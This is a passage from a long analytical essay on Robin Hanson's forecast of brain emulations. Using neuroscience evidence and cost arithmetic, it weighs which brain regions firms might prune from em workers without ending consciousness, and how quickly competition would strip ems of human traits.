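Of the theories of consciousness, Lamme's recurrent processing theory seems to imply the least risk from removing whole faculties, but it gives the strongest reason to worry about replacing them with cheaper programs. An engineer might find a program that recognises words on a page in a single forward sweep, without the feedback the lawyer's visual cortex used. It would produce the same words and cost less to run. According to the theory, the lawyer would no longer see the page but would still know what was on it.

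### Living without a cerebellum

All three theories agree that the cerebellum, which holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, contributes little to consciousness. The Chinese mother and American office worker mentioned earlier, both born without a cerebellum, can describe their lives. *An information integration theory of consciousness*, an early statement of integrated information theory, notes that injuring or removing the cerebellum has little direct effect on experience. It suggests that this is because distant patches of the cerebellum work almost independently.

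These cases are rare, and the survivors may not be typical. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* reports that people with the condition have high mortality and that most retain small remnants of the missing tissue. *Small but Mighty* disputes a popular story that such people function normally. Every well-studied case involved problems with both movement and thinking, including delayed language and poor results at school. These problems matter a great deal to an employer, but learning to talk late does not make someone less conscious.

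The cerebellum may also influence how awake the rest of the brain is. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on certain cerebellar cells in animals. This sped up the animals' recovery from deep anaesthesia, while switching the cells off delayed it. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* reports that cerebellar activity varies somewhat with a person's level of consciousness. Neither finding shows that a brain needs a cerebellum to be conscious, because something can affect alertness without being necessary for consciousness, as coffee does. A careful engineer would keep or replace the signals that the cerebellum normally sends to the cortex, and could probably remove the rest without ending the em's experience.

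### One hemisphere, and the half that surgeons leave behind

Children's brains can adapt to losing a hemisphere, so the Wada test gives better evidence about adults. Doctors inject an anaesthetic into the artery that supplies one hemisphere to find out what the other can do by itself. The other hemisphere has no time to rewire, and patients can usually still respond. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, conclude from a large literature of this kind that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness.

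One experiment studied the hemisphere that is disconnected in a hemispherotomy. In this operation, surgeons cut the connections between a child's diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The isolated hemisphere no longer receives sensory input, except smell in some patients, and cannot control any muscles. The child wakes up and talks using the other hemisphere, but nobody can question the isolated one. It might still have experiences of its own, like an endless dream.

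Colombo and colleagues studied ten children, seven of whom had a whole hemisphere disconnected and three a large part of one. They recorded each child's brain activity with scalp electrodes while the child was awake, before surgery and again between seven months and three years afterwards. Their main measure was how steeply signal strength falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. After surgery it became steeper on the isolated side in all ten children. When compared with recordings of 44 healthy children awake and napping, activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness, while activity on the isolated side resembled the deeper stages of sleep.

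They take the isolated cortex's slow waves as provisional support for absent or reduced awareness. But people sometimes have conscious experiences in deep sleep. A survey they cite found no such experience in about 70% of cases during its deepest stage, and some in the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also show strong slow rhythms while awake. The comparison with natural sleep is imperfect too, because the isolated cortex's slow waves were weaker and longer.

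In the study, surgery had also cut the healthy side's links to the other hemisphere, but the healthy side showed no significant slowing. The researchers therefore think the isolated side fell into its sleep-like state mainly because it had lost input from deep structures such as the brainstem and thalamus, which keep the cortex awake. If engineers removed those structures from an em without replacing their signals, the em would probably enter the same state and do no work. A firm would notice immediately and supply the signals.

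The finding is therefore less reassuring about ems than about the children. If a firm kept two useful regions of the lawyer's cortex running, cut the links between them to save computation, and fed each a waking signal, neither would have the slow waves that suggest an absence of experience. The firm might then have created two subjects in one em, the divided outcome.

### Memory, language and the default mode network

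Losing the ability to form lasting memories does not end experience. In 1953 surgeons removed tissue from the inner part of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes. He could remember almost no new events for the remaining 55 years of his life, but he still chatted, joked and did crosswords. An infection destroyed the memory of Clive Wearing, a British musician, in 1985. He filled his diaries with entries saying that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier ones, but he was certainly conscious when he wrote each entry.

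Amnesia changes what people think about. In *Mind-Wandering in People with Hippocampal Damage*, Cornelia McCormick, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues (2018) shadowed six men with damage to the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on. They repeatedly asked the men what was on their minds over several days. The men's minds wandered as often as those of healthy people, but they mostly thought in words about the present, while healthy people pictured scenes from the past and future. *Neuropsychology of Consciousness* interprets such evidence as showing that the hippocampus influences the time span and type of conscious thought. A spur with the same damage would have a narrower experience. It would also forget the start of a long contract before reaching the end, so a firm would have little reason to prune the hippocampus.

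The evidence on language is more indirect. People who have lost most of their ability to speak and understand language after a stroke can still play games, recognise their families and show distress at not being understood. Some recover enough to describe what the weeks without language were like. An em that lost its language areas would probably remain conscious, but it couldn't draft contracts, so firms would make this cut in ems that do visual or mechanical work, such as the plumber.

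The default mode network is harder to judge, because no patient has lost the whole network and nothing else. The two earlier brain-scanning studies that Colombo and colleagues discuss found it still active in disconnected hemispheres, and one team thought this might mean an "island of awareness". But the network can also stay active in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so its activity is weak evidence of awareness. Psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences, which suggests that experience doesn't depend on its working normally.

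However, disrupting one of its main hubs can have a drastic effect. *Disrupting posterior cingulate connectivity disconnects consciousness from the external environment* (Guillaume Herbet and colleagues, 2014) describes a man who was awake during brain surgery and stopped responding whenever the surgeon electrically stimulated the fibres beneath the hub. Afterwards he said that he had been in a dream, outside the operating room. This was a single patient, and stimulation can spread to other regions. But his experience apparently continued while he was out of contact with the world, so an observer who judged only by his behaviour would have wrongly thought him unconscious.

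### The test of rival theories

None of the theories has been confirmed, so nobody can say which of their requirements are real. The largest attempt to test two of them against each other was *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiment, what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

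The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. They chose clearly visible images so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people were seeing, with a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Using the prefrontal electrodes, software could identify whether someone was looking at a face or an object about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It could not identify which way a face was pointing from those electrodes, but it could about 95% of the time from electrodes at the back of the brain. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed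 the predicted pair of bursts. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but those areas did not.

The result weakens the case for treating the front of the brain as the seat of experience. If people clearly see which way a face is pointing and the prefrontal cortex doesn't carry that detail, the detail may depend on areas further back. Ferrante and colleagues say the result is also a problem for higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of experience, but not for those in which it only makes content conscious. The accountant EVR remained talkative and alert after his operation, so at least some frontal cuts leave the person conscious.

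But the experiment doesn't justify removing the prefrontal cortex, because the researchers recorded from working brains and didn't switch anything off. They were also testing where in the human brain each theory's process happens, and they acknowledge that theorists could keep the core idea and place the process elsewhere in the brain. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and attributes this partly to the measurements. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up experiments on monkeys and mice.

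### Why asking the em would not settle it

If scientists can't identify the parts needed for consciousness in advance, a firm might prune the lawyer and ask her whether she is still conscious. Karnofsky gives weight to a copy's answer because the copy reasons exactly as he does. After pruning, the lawyer no longer reasons exactly as she did, so this argument for believing her fails.

An em without language, or a part of a divided em that had lost its connection to speech, could be conscious and unable to say so. An em could also say that she is conscious when she is not, or when she has lost much more than she realises. People with Anton's syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual cortex, yet insist that they can see, and describe rooms that are not there. The parts of the brain that produce the words "I can see" can evidently keep working after sight has gone. A cut might leave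 an em saying "I feel fine" in the same way, especially if engineers had trained a program to supply the signals that used to precede those words.

A reduced emulation's work wouldn't show whether it was still conscious, since the firm would choose cuts that left the work unchanged. Its own reports might not show this either. The firm might discard copies that complained of feeling strange, because complaints would worry customers, and keep those that gave reassuring answers.

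Ems would allow an experiment that nobody can perform on a human. The firm could remove an area, run the lawyer for an hour, put the area back and ask what the hour was like. Sleep researchers do something similar when they wake people and ask whether they were dreaming. A clear and detailed account would be good evidence that she had been conscious, but the test could rarely show that she had not been. If she remembered nothing, she might have had no experience, or she might have had one and failed to store it, like a patient on an amnestic drug. A vague account would be even harder to interpret, because her restored brain might fill the gap with plausible but false memories.

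### Which cuts firms would make

On this evidence, the cuts least likely to end consciousness are the cerebellum and the senses a job doesn't use. An em lawyer who worked by ear would lose the experience of seeing but keep a single, rich experience of everything else. Removing language or the ability to form new memories would probably also leave a conscious subject, though with a narrower life. One complete hemisphere appears to be enough for consciousness, but losing the other would leave many adults unable to do their jobs. It is doubtful whether consciousness would survive cuts that break up the long-range network between the front and back of the cortex, remove the hubs of the default mode network, or replace feedback loops with one-way programs. Engineers would have little reason to touch the brainstem and thalamus.

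How soon a firm would reach cuts that put consciousness in doubt depends on whether the cost of running an em scales with the number of neurons or the mass of the brain tissue emulated. If it scaled with neurons, a firm that had already removed the cerebellum would also have to remove about half the cortex to save 90%, the top of Hanson's suggested range. That would leave roughly as many neurons as one hemisphere holds, and people can be conscious with that many.

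The prospects for consciousness are much worse if the cost of emulating a brain region is proportional to its mass. Removing the cerebellum and the visual areas would then save only about 30%, so to save even 50% the firm would have to cut another 20 percentage points from the rest of the cortex. Areas for touch and movement could supply some of that, but further cuts would fall on the network that workspace theory treats as essential. If engineers saved 90% and left the deep structures alone, about a fortieth of the cortex would remain.

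Some readers think firms would remove consciousness on purpose. Tom West, commenting on Caplan's review, proposed keeping the intellect and eliminating self-awareness, so that nobody would have to motivate ems or fear them. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that one could remove without breaking the rest. West thought people able to emulate a brain, with an endless supply of copies to experiment on, would soon find out.

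Hanson's answer is a good reason to doubt that firms would deliberately remove self-awareness, but they could do it by accident. Engineers don't need a theory of self-awareness to try cuts and keep any that don't lose the firm its contracts, so they might never know what else a removed area had done.

Some work seems to depend on an em's conscious experience, which protects that experience from pruning. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* reports that conscious processing involves a wider network of brain areas than unconscious processing of the same thing. When neurological disorders separate people's actions from consciousness, the actions often look impulsive or inappropriate, as if they didn't take account of everything the person knows. A lawyer who must connect clause 14 with a letter from last March, a client's tone of voice and a recent judgment would do noticeably worse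 work if a cut stopped her from bringing these together. Checking that invoices add up requires combining much less information, so ems in simple, repetitive jobs would be most likely to lose the brain areas whose role in consciousness is uncertain.

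## How long emulations would stay recognizably human

The cuts that put consciousness in doubt would be among the hardest to find, so whether firms found them would depend heavily on how long they searched. Hanson expects ems to stay recognizably human throughout the period he forecasts, while Alexander expects employers to strip them down quickly. Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Hanson's period covers a year or two and he doesn't claim that ems would remain so afterwards.

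### The selection argument

Alexander set out his reasoning in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, which he published on Slate Star Codex in July 2014, almost two years before he reviewed Hanson's book. He assumes that huge numbers of digital minds compete so hard that each earns only a bare living, and that these minds can edit themselves and one another. He is fairly sure that these conditions together would eliminate everything that isn't directly and maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies.

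Competition can remove an interest in art even if nobody dislikes art. Suppose two clans offer equally good contract lawyers, but one clan's lawyers spend 2% of their running time on music. The other clan removes its lawyers' wish for music and charges 2% less. Wages barely cover the cost of hardware, so the musical clan can match that price only by giving up music too. If it refuses, it loses its customers and then its machines. The remaining clans then face the same pressure to give up other habits that cost money.

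Alexander carries this argument into the far future. He imagines that a few agents would still give up income for a principle during the first million years, and then die out. The surviving agents would be tiny, fast and governed mostly by reflex, so an outsider studying a region full of them might mistake their trading for a law of physics. His one hope is that patterns in the trade might start to copy themselves, evolve and eventually think. He warns that the essay falls into "total crackpottery" about halfway through, but the selection argument comes before that point and doesn't depend on the rest.

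The argument depends on the competition lasting. Alexander himself thinks a "singleton" more likely, meaning a single authority that controls the world and could stop the competition. He also overstates his case with the word "directly". If lunch with colleagues wins the lawyer a client next year, a clan that cut out lunches would lose money. The argument gives good reason to expect that whatever is unprofitable will be cut, but it doesn't show which human faculties are unprofitable, or how soon anyone would find out.

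### Hanson's reasons for expecting human-like ems

Ems would start with a full set of human desires. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson where an artificial mind's desires would come from. Hanson answered that ems would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and would keep mostly the same range, including desires that no longer served a purpose. An employer would have to find each unprofitable desire and remove it without damaging the others.

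Hanson also thinks engineers would do better to repair and repurpose inherited faculties than to start again, as he argued about breaks and daydreaming. But this would preserve the parts of a mind better than it would preserve the person. Two of the tiny bones that carry sound through a mammal's middle ear were part of the jaw joint in its distant ancestors. An employer might likewise keep the part of the lawyer that used to worry about her children and make it worry about deadlines.

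Hanson expects the most entrenched features of the human mind to last longest, namely those that support social interaction, those that embody shared standards, and those that humans share with most mammals. The economic reason for keeping the social features is fairly clear, since if one clan changed how its members read faces or take turns in conversation, everyone else would find them awkward to work with. Features common to mammals, such as fear, sleep and play, are very old, and newer parts of the brain have presumably come to rely on them.

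This list seems to conflict with another of his forecasts. He expects ems to be less inclined to have sex and care for the young, though both are among the most basic mammalian behaviors. The forecasts are consistent if engineers keep all the entrenched features but make some of them operate less often.

Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* considers what would happen once software from human brains ran on the same hardware as other software. In August 2017 Hanson polled his Twitter followers, a poor sample of opinion, and only a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly to the kind programmers write now. Those who expected it to lose were mostly thinking of kinds of software that nobody has invented yet. Hanson concluded that human-like software has no known overall disadvantage against its existing rivals and has the advantage of fitting our languages, firms and laws. He says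 it is at least as likely as those rivals to have winning descendants. He also says those descendants will probably change a lot, which means they could dominate the economy without resembling a person.

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson considers which jobs would go to the brain's "code" and which to ordinary software. Programmers who need something new can write a separate piece of code. Over time, people adapt these pieces until they become fragile, then rewrite them from scratch. Evolution couldn't keep adding pieces this way, because brain tissue takes up space and burns energy, so it had to keep reorganising what was already there. Hanson thinks this made brain code harder to take apart but better integrated and slower to decay. He therefore expects it to have a long future in broad, stable jobs that connect with many others, and ordinary software to do better at narrow tasks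 that change quickly.

This argument for human-like ems is stronger than Hanson suggests. An em who checks invoices could do without far more of her brain than one who drafts treaties, but ordinary software would take over invoice checking first. If software did most of the narrow work, few ems would remain in the jobs that allow the deepest cuts, and the others would need most of their minds.

Some jobs might need some human traits but not others. A commenter on Hanson's post about the polls suggests an em that flags interesting satellite photographs, which takes human judgement but no speech. Other examples are a help-line worker that cannot take offence, even if callers swear at it all day, and a programmer with no interest in sex or personal glory. The commenter adds that a change in behaviour need not be very large for ordinary people to stop seeing something as human. Another commenter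 replied that firms need speech and higher thinking from their workers, and that when single cells joined into larger organisms, they mostly put their old systems to new uses.

Hanson limits his forecast to the early em era, and in the book's *Introduction* he calls its contents "educated and often weak guesses". He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that he was describing the em world "at least for a while", and in his reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias he offers no long-term assurances. He also says he is not claiming that our very distant descendants will have minds like ours.

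His view of the distant future is close to Alexander's. He expects competition to leave our descendants superbly adapted to their surroundings and living near subsistence, unless a strong, universe-wide government regulates reproduction. He thinks the human brain is far from the physical limits of efficiency, so those descendants would either have the same abilities using far fewer resources or have many more abilities.

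A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor considers Hanson's book too conservative to address these longer-term prospects. According to the reviewer, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before the gains tail off, and assumes that ems will stay too opaque for dramatic redesign for quite a while. The reviewer finds Hanson's reasons somewhat plausible but doubts that they will convince many sceptics.

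### How much research fits into a short era

Hanson bases his estimate of a year or two on a pattern in economic history. The foraging, farming and industrial economies each doubled in size between seven and ten times. An economy that doubled every month would double ten times in under a year, and a new kind of economy might then replace it. In the *Introduction* he calls such predictions "fantastic" and admits that they rest on a few poorly understood data points.

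Most ems would experience about a thousand years in that time, according to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Hanson's book gives a figure of several thousand. So if redesigning a mind mainly takes patient work, the shortness of the era is a weak reason to think nobody would manage it.

Hanson prefers to measure time in economic doublings. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, an economy that doubled every month would seem to double every 83 years, while ours doubles about every fifteen. He therefore expects ems to find their world more stable than we find ours, and growth to come more from extra ems than from new ideas. He also thinks fast minds would do little to speed up growth. That makes sense for work that has to wait for a factory or a chemical reaction. Research on em minds would involve little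 waiting, because the researchers, their subjects and the laboratory would all be software, so it would probably gain more from fast researchers than any other science.

Hanson has another reason to expect slow progress, though he gives it in a discussion of AI. He says that extra research funding usually produces much less than a proportionate increase in results. Alexander's *Book Review* reports that the study Hanson cited compared crop productivity with government spending on agricultural research. Alexander thought this was a weak basis for a claim about other fields and private money. Still, diminishing returns are common in research, and the easy cuts would come first. But even if researchers learned no more in the last 500 years of an em era than in the first 50, they would still have learned a good deal.

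Ems would keep their human traits for years if clans could compete only by growing. A musical clan that grew 2% less each month than an equally large rival would still be 78% of its rival's size after a year. But customers can switch to the rival's cheaper lawyers at once, because the rival can make as many copies as the work requires and run them on machines the musical clan can no longer afford. Price competition could therefore displace the musical clan within days.

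### When a cut pays

A firm gains from a cut when the research costs less than the total saving across all copies for as long as the firm can use the result. The number of copies could be very large. Hanson expects many billions of ems, most of them from about a thousand clans, so an average clan would have millions of members.

If a million copies do a job around the clock, a cut that saves 1% frees enough hardware for 10,000 ems. The clan could therefore employ almost 10,000 researchers for a subjective year to find that cut and recover the money within the next year. With a thousand copies, the same cut would pay for only ten researchers.

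The search could be thorough. Removing one area at a time from the 360 areas of the lawyer's cortex takes about 65,000 tests, as described earlier. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that spoils one contract in a thousand, the firm must try 3,000 contracts in each test. If each contract takes an hour, the search takes about 195 million hours of running time, or roughly 22,000 years for one em. If it finds a cut that reduces running time by 10%, a clan of a million copies would save that much time in 81 subjective days, or about two hours by the calendar, while a clan of a thousand would need more than two subjective centuries.

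Copies would also make the search quick. If the firm could rent hardware for a million test copies in the first round, it could test every candidate area in parallel and would need at most 360 one-hour rounds. That is fifteen subjective days, or about 22 minutes of real time for ems running a thousand times faster than humans.

Ems in the most common jobs would therefore lose the most of their minds, and those with unusual jobs would keep more. Some of this protection would be temporary, because a clan that had mapped its plumbers' brains would already know a lot about the brains of the few copies that restored old organs. Hanson also expects firms to define jobs more narrowly than they do now. If a clan of a million were spread evenly over a thousand specialities, each would have only a thousand copies, so a separate search for every speciality would be unattractive.

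### What trials would miss

Some damage shows only after years. A lawyer who had lost part of her sense of irony might do excellent work on contracts while her clients gradually left. Testing more copies doesn't reveal such damage sooner, because a hundred copies tested for one year each show only first-year effects.

Cost and time would rarely prevent long trials. Running 100 pruned copies for fifty subjective years would use 5,000 years of running time, half of what the 1% cut would save in a year on a job done by a million copies. At a million times human speed, which should cost no more per subjective hour, the fifty years would pass in about 26 minutes.

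The firm would have more trouble supplying the other people in the trial. The lawyer's clients run at their own speeds and belong to other clans, which would not lend out copies of them for fifty years of meetings. Members of her own clan could play the clients, but they would probably share her sense of humour and overlook the same faults. Cuts would therefore be riskiest in jobs that depend on dealing with strangers, which fits Hanson's view that the social features of the mind will last longest.

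A clan with a million identical workers also risks having them all fail together. If a hidden fault idles every copy for four subjective days in a year, the clan loses more than a 1% cut saves. It can restore the old version from a saved state, but it may have more trouble winning back customers. A cautious clan might test each cut in a tenth of its copies and wait before extending it to the rest, which would slow the stripping but not stop it.

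Shared standards would restrain firms mainly where different kinds of minds have to deal with each other. A firm that copied whole teams of spurs could change all the members at once, so that an odd way of talking still worked within the team. Back-office ems might then become strange to outsiders long before those who deal with the public.

A whole worker can also move to another job when the first one disappears, and a pruned worker often can't. That flexibility is worth a great deal today, but it would be worth less to an em employer, who could prune a fresh copy of the saved lawyer for the new job. At typical em speeds the employer would rarely need to, because jobs would seldom change within a career. Slower ems would see their jobs change, and Hanson expects the smartest ems to specialise less in unstable jobs, so employers would have more reason to keep both kinds whole.

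### What might stop the process

Some ems would refuse to be pruned, which could hold off small cuts but not large ones. Suppose a whole em costs *c* per subjective hour to run and works twelve hours of a subjective day, so that each working hour costs 2*c*. A pruned rival who does the same work on 10% less computing costs 1.8*c* per working hour. The whole em can match that by working thirteen hours and twenty minutes a day, and many people might give up eighty minutes of daily leisure to keep that part of their mind. But if pruning halves the rival's running cost and reduces her output by only 5%, the whole em would have to work 22.8 hours a day to match her.

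Refusal would achieve even less if a few willing people were enough, as with low wages. Alexander notes that an em economy could ignore the 99% of people who are morally horrified and use the 1% who don't mind. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thought people facing starvation in a low-wage economy would accept extensive changes to their minds for little more than a promise not to be "left in abject pain".

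A clan could refuse on behalf of all its members, which would be much more effective. Hanson expects clans to police their members anyway, so they would have the means to forbid certain cuts. The cost would depend on which copies the rule protected. Suppose each continuing copy makes 100 eight-hour spurs a day and the clan can halve a mind's running cost without harming its work. If the clan prunes only the spurs, its running costs are about 3% higher than those of a rival that prunes everyone. Protecting the spurs as well would almost double its costs. Competition would therefore put much less pressure on a rule that protected only the continuing lawyer, and a clan slightly better than its rivals might keep that rule for a long time.

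The thousand leading clans might also agree to limit pruning. They would know one another well, and a thousand parties can negotiate more easily than billions. But each would gain by cheating, and anyone outside the agreement could undercut them all. In the reading group's discussion of self-governing clans, a commenter pointed out that less efficient clans would have to defend their resources indefinitely against more efficient ones, which might use armies, hacking, persuasion or politics. Another said the problem would be easy if a single power could enforce the rules, but that creating such a power is the hardest part.

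Customers might pay extra for whole minds. Biological humans would be rich, and some would want a singer, a nurse or a companion with an ordinary inner life. However, Hanson expects biological humans' share of the world's wealth to fall even as total wealth grows fast, and most ems would be selling to firms or to other ems with little money to spare. Customers also rarely see back-office workers. Some customers might even prefer an incomplete mind. A caller who swears at a help line, for example, might be happier talking to someone who can't be upset by it.

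Law could be the most direct way to stop pruning, but Hanson mostly assumes it would not do so. He thinks people could control their own evolution only by coordinating worldwide, and that partial controls might not help at all. A limit on copying that some can evade selects for those who are good at evading it, and governments that allot the right to reproduce according to political power select for those who are good at getting power.

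Fast economic growth would make national laws hard to maintain. Suppose one country banned pruning, and its economy therefore doubled every forty days while its neighbour's doubled every thirty. After a year, the neighbour's economy would have grown about eight times as much. The first country's voters might not keep the ban that long, and its army might not be able to protect it.

But Hanson assumes weak regulation rather than deriving it, and he lists laws against copying and stronger global government among the variations he considers. Several of his other forecasts would make enforcement easier than it is now. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible for ems, partly because leaders could run faster than everyone else. His police spurs could compare a firm's ems with earlier saved states to find illegal cuts. Shulman's loyal, regularly reset inspectors would suit the same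 work across borders. A government that could prevent pruning in these ways could just as easily decide which unpruned minds were allowed to exist.

### Dates and values

Hanson thinks Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main claims. In his reply, he attributes their disagreement to two side issues, how likely cheap ems are to come next and how valuable their civilisation would be. He leaves out how quickly ems would change. The forecasts look further apart than they are when readers overlook the periods they cover.

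| | Period he has in mind | What he expects | How he judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The first calendar year or two | Hard-working minds near the human range | Most ems are glad to exist |
| Alexander | Soon after ems arrive | Drugged workers who think only of their task | Little better than an economy with no people in it |
| Bostrom | The long run | Minds that outsource much of their thinking and may not be conscious | Possibly nobody there to benefit |

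Bostrom and Hanson hardly contradict each other, since Bostrom describes what might happen after Hanson's forecast ends. Bostrom doubts that evolution leads to progress, and warns that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new conditions. Hanson's account of the distant future allows for such losses.

Alexander and Hanson do disagree about the early era. Alexander was exaggerating when he wrote that ems would suppress sex within ten minutes, but a fast em would experience even those ten minutes as a week. Given the costs above, he seems closer to right about spurs in common jobs, where employers could find and test many cuts within days. Hanson seems closer to right about continuing copies, ems in rare or complicated jobs, and ems who have to get on with strangers. All this assumes that engineers can switch off brain areas and replace their signals fairly easily.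 If every cut needs years of new design work, Hanson's forecast could hold for most ems throughout the era.

Hanson and Alexander disagree most sharply about the value of ems whose minds have lost nothing. Hanson admires workaholics and sees no reason to value an em less because she loves her job. Alexander concedes that on utilitarian grounds, which count only how well lives go, it is hard to object to a world where everyone happily works eighteen hours a day because employers chose people who like it. He objects anyway, saying that his values are "provincial and arbitrary" but they are his, and he would make any sacrifice to defend them. He also distrusts people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value, because they usually imagine descendants only slightly more progressive than themselves.

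Hanson answers this sort of objection by comparing the objectors to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. He says parents may be right to do so if the child has betrayed something central to them, but they should first find out how the child lives and what the child thinks of them. He wants readers to see the em world through its residents' eyes, and says that if readers still want to disown their descendants, he can't confidently tell them they are wrong. The comparison works less well once employers can adjust what the residents enjoy. An em whose employer has tweaked her to love contracts would defend them whatever her life was like, so her defense is weaker evidence than a child's own opinion of her way of life.

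Hanson and Alexander disagree less about minds that have lost almost everything. Hanson doubts how productive thoughtless workers would be, but he doesn't say that an economy of them would be good. He also asked whether ems with quiet default mode networks might be empty shells. He and Alexander mostly disagree about when that outcome would arrive. A biological human might wait only an extra year or two to see which of them was right, but in that time an em family of colleagues and friends could live through ten or twenty century-long careers.
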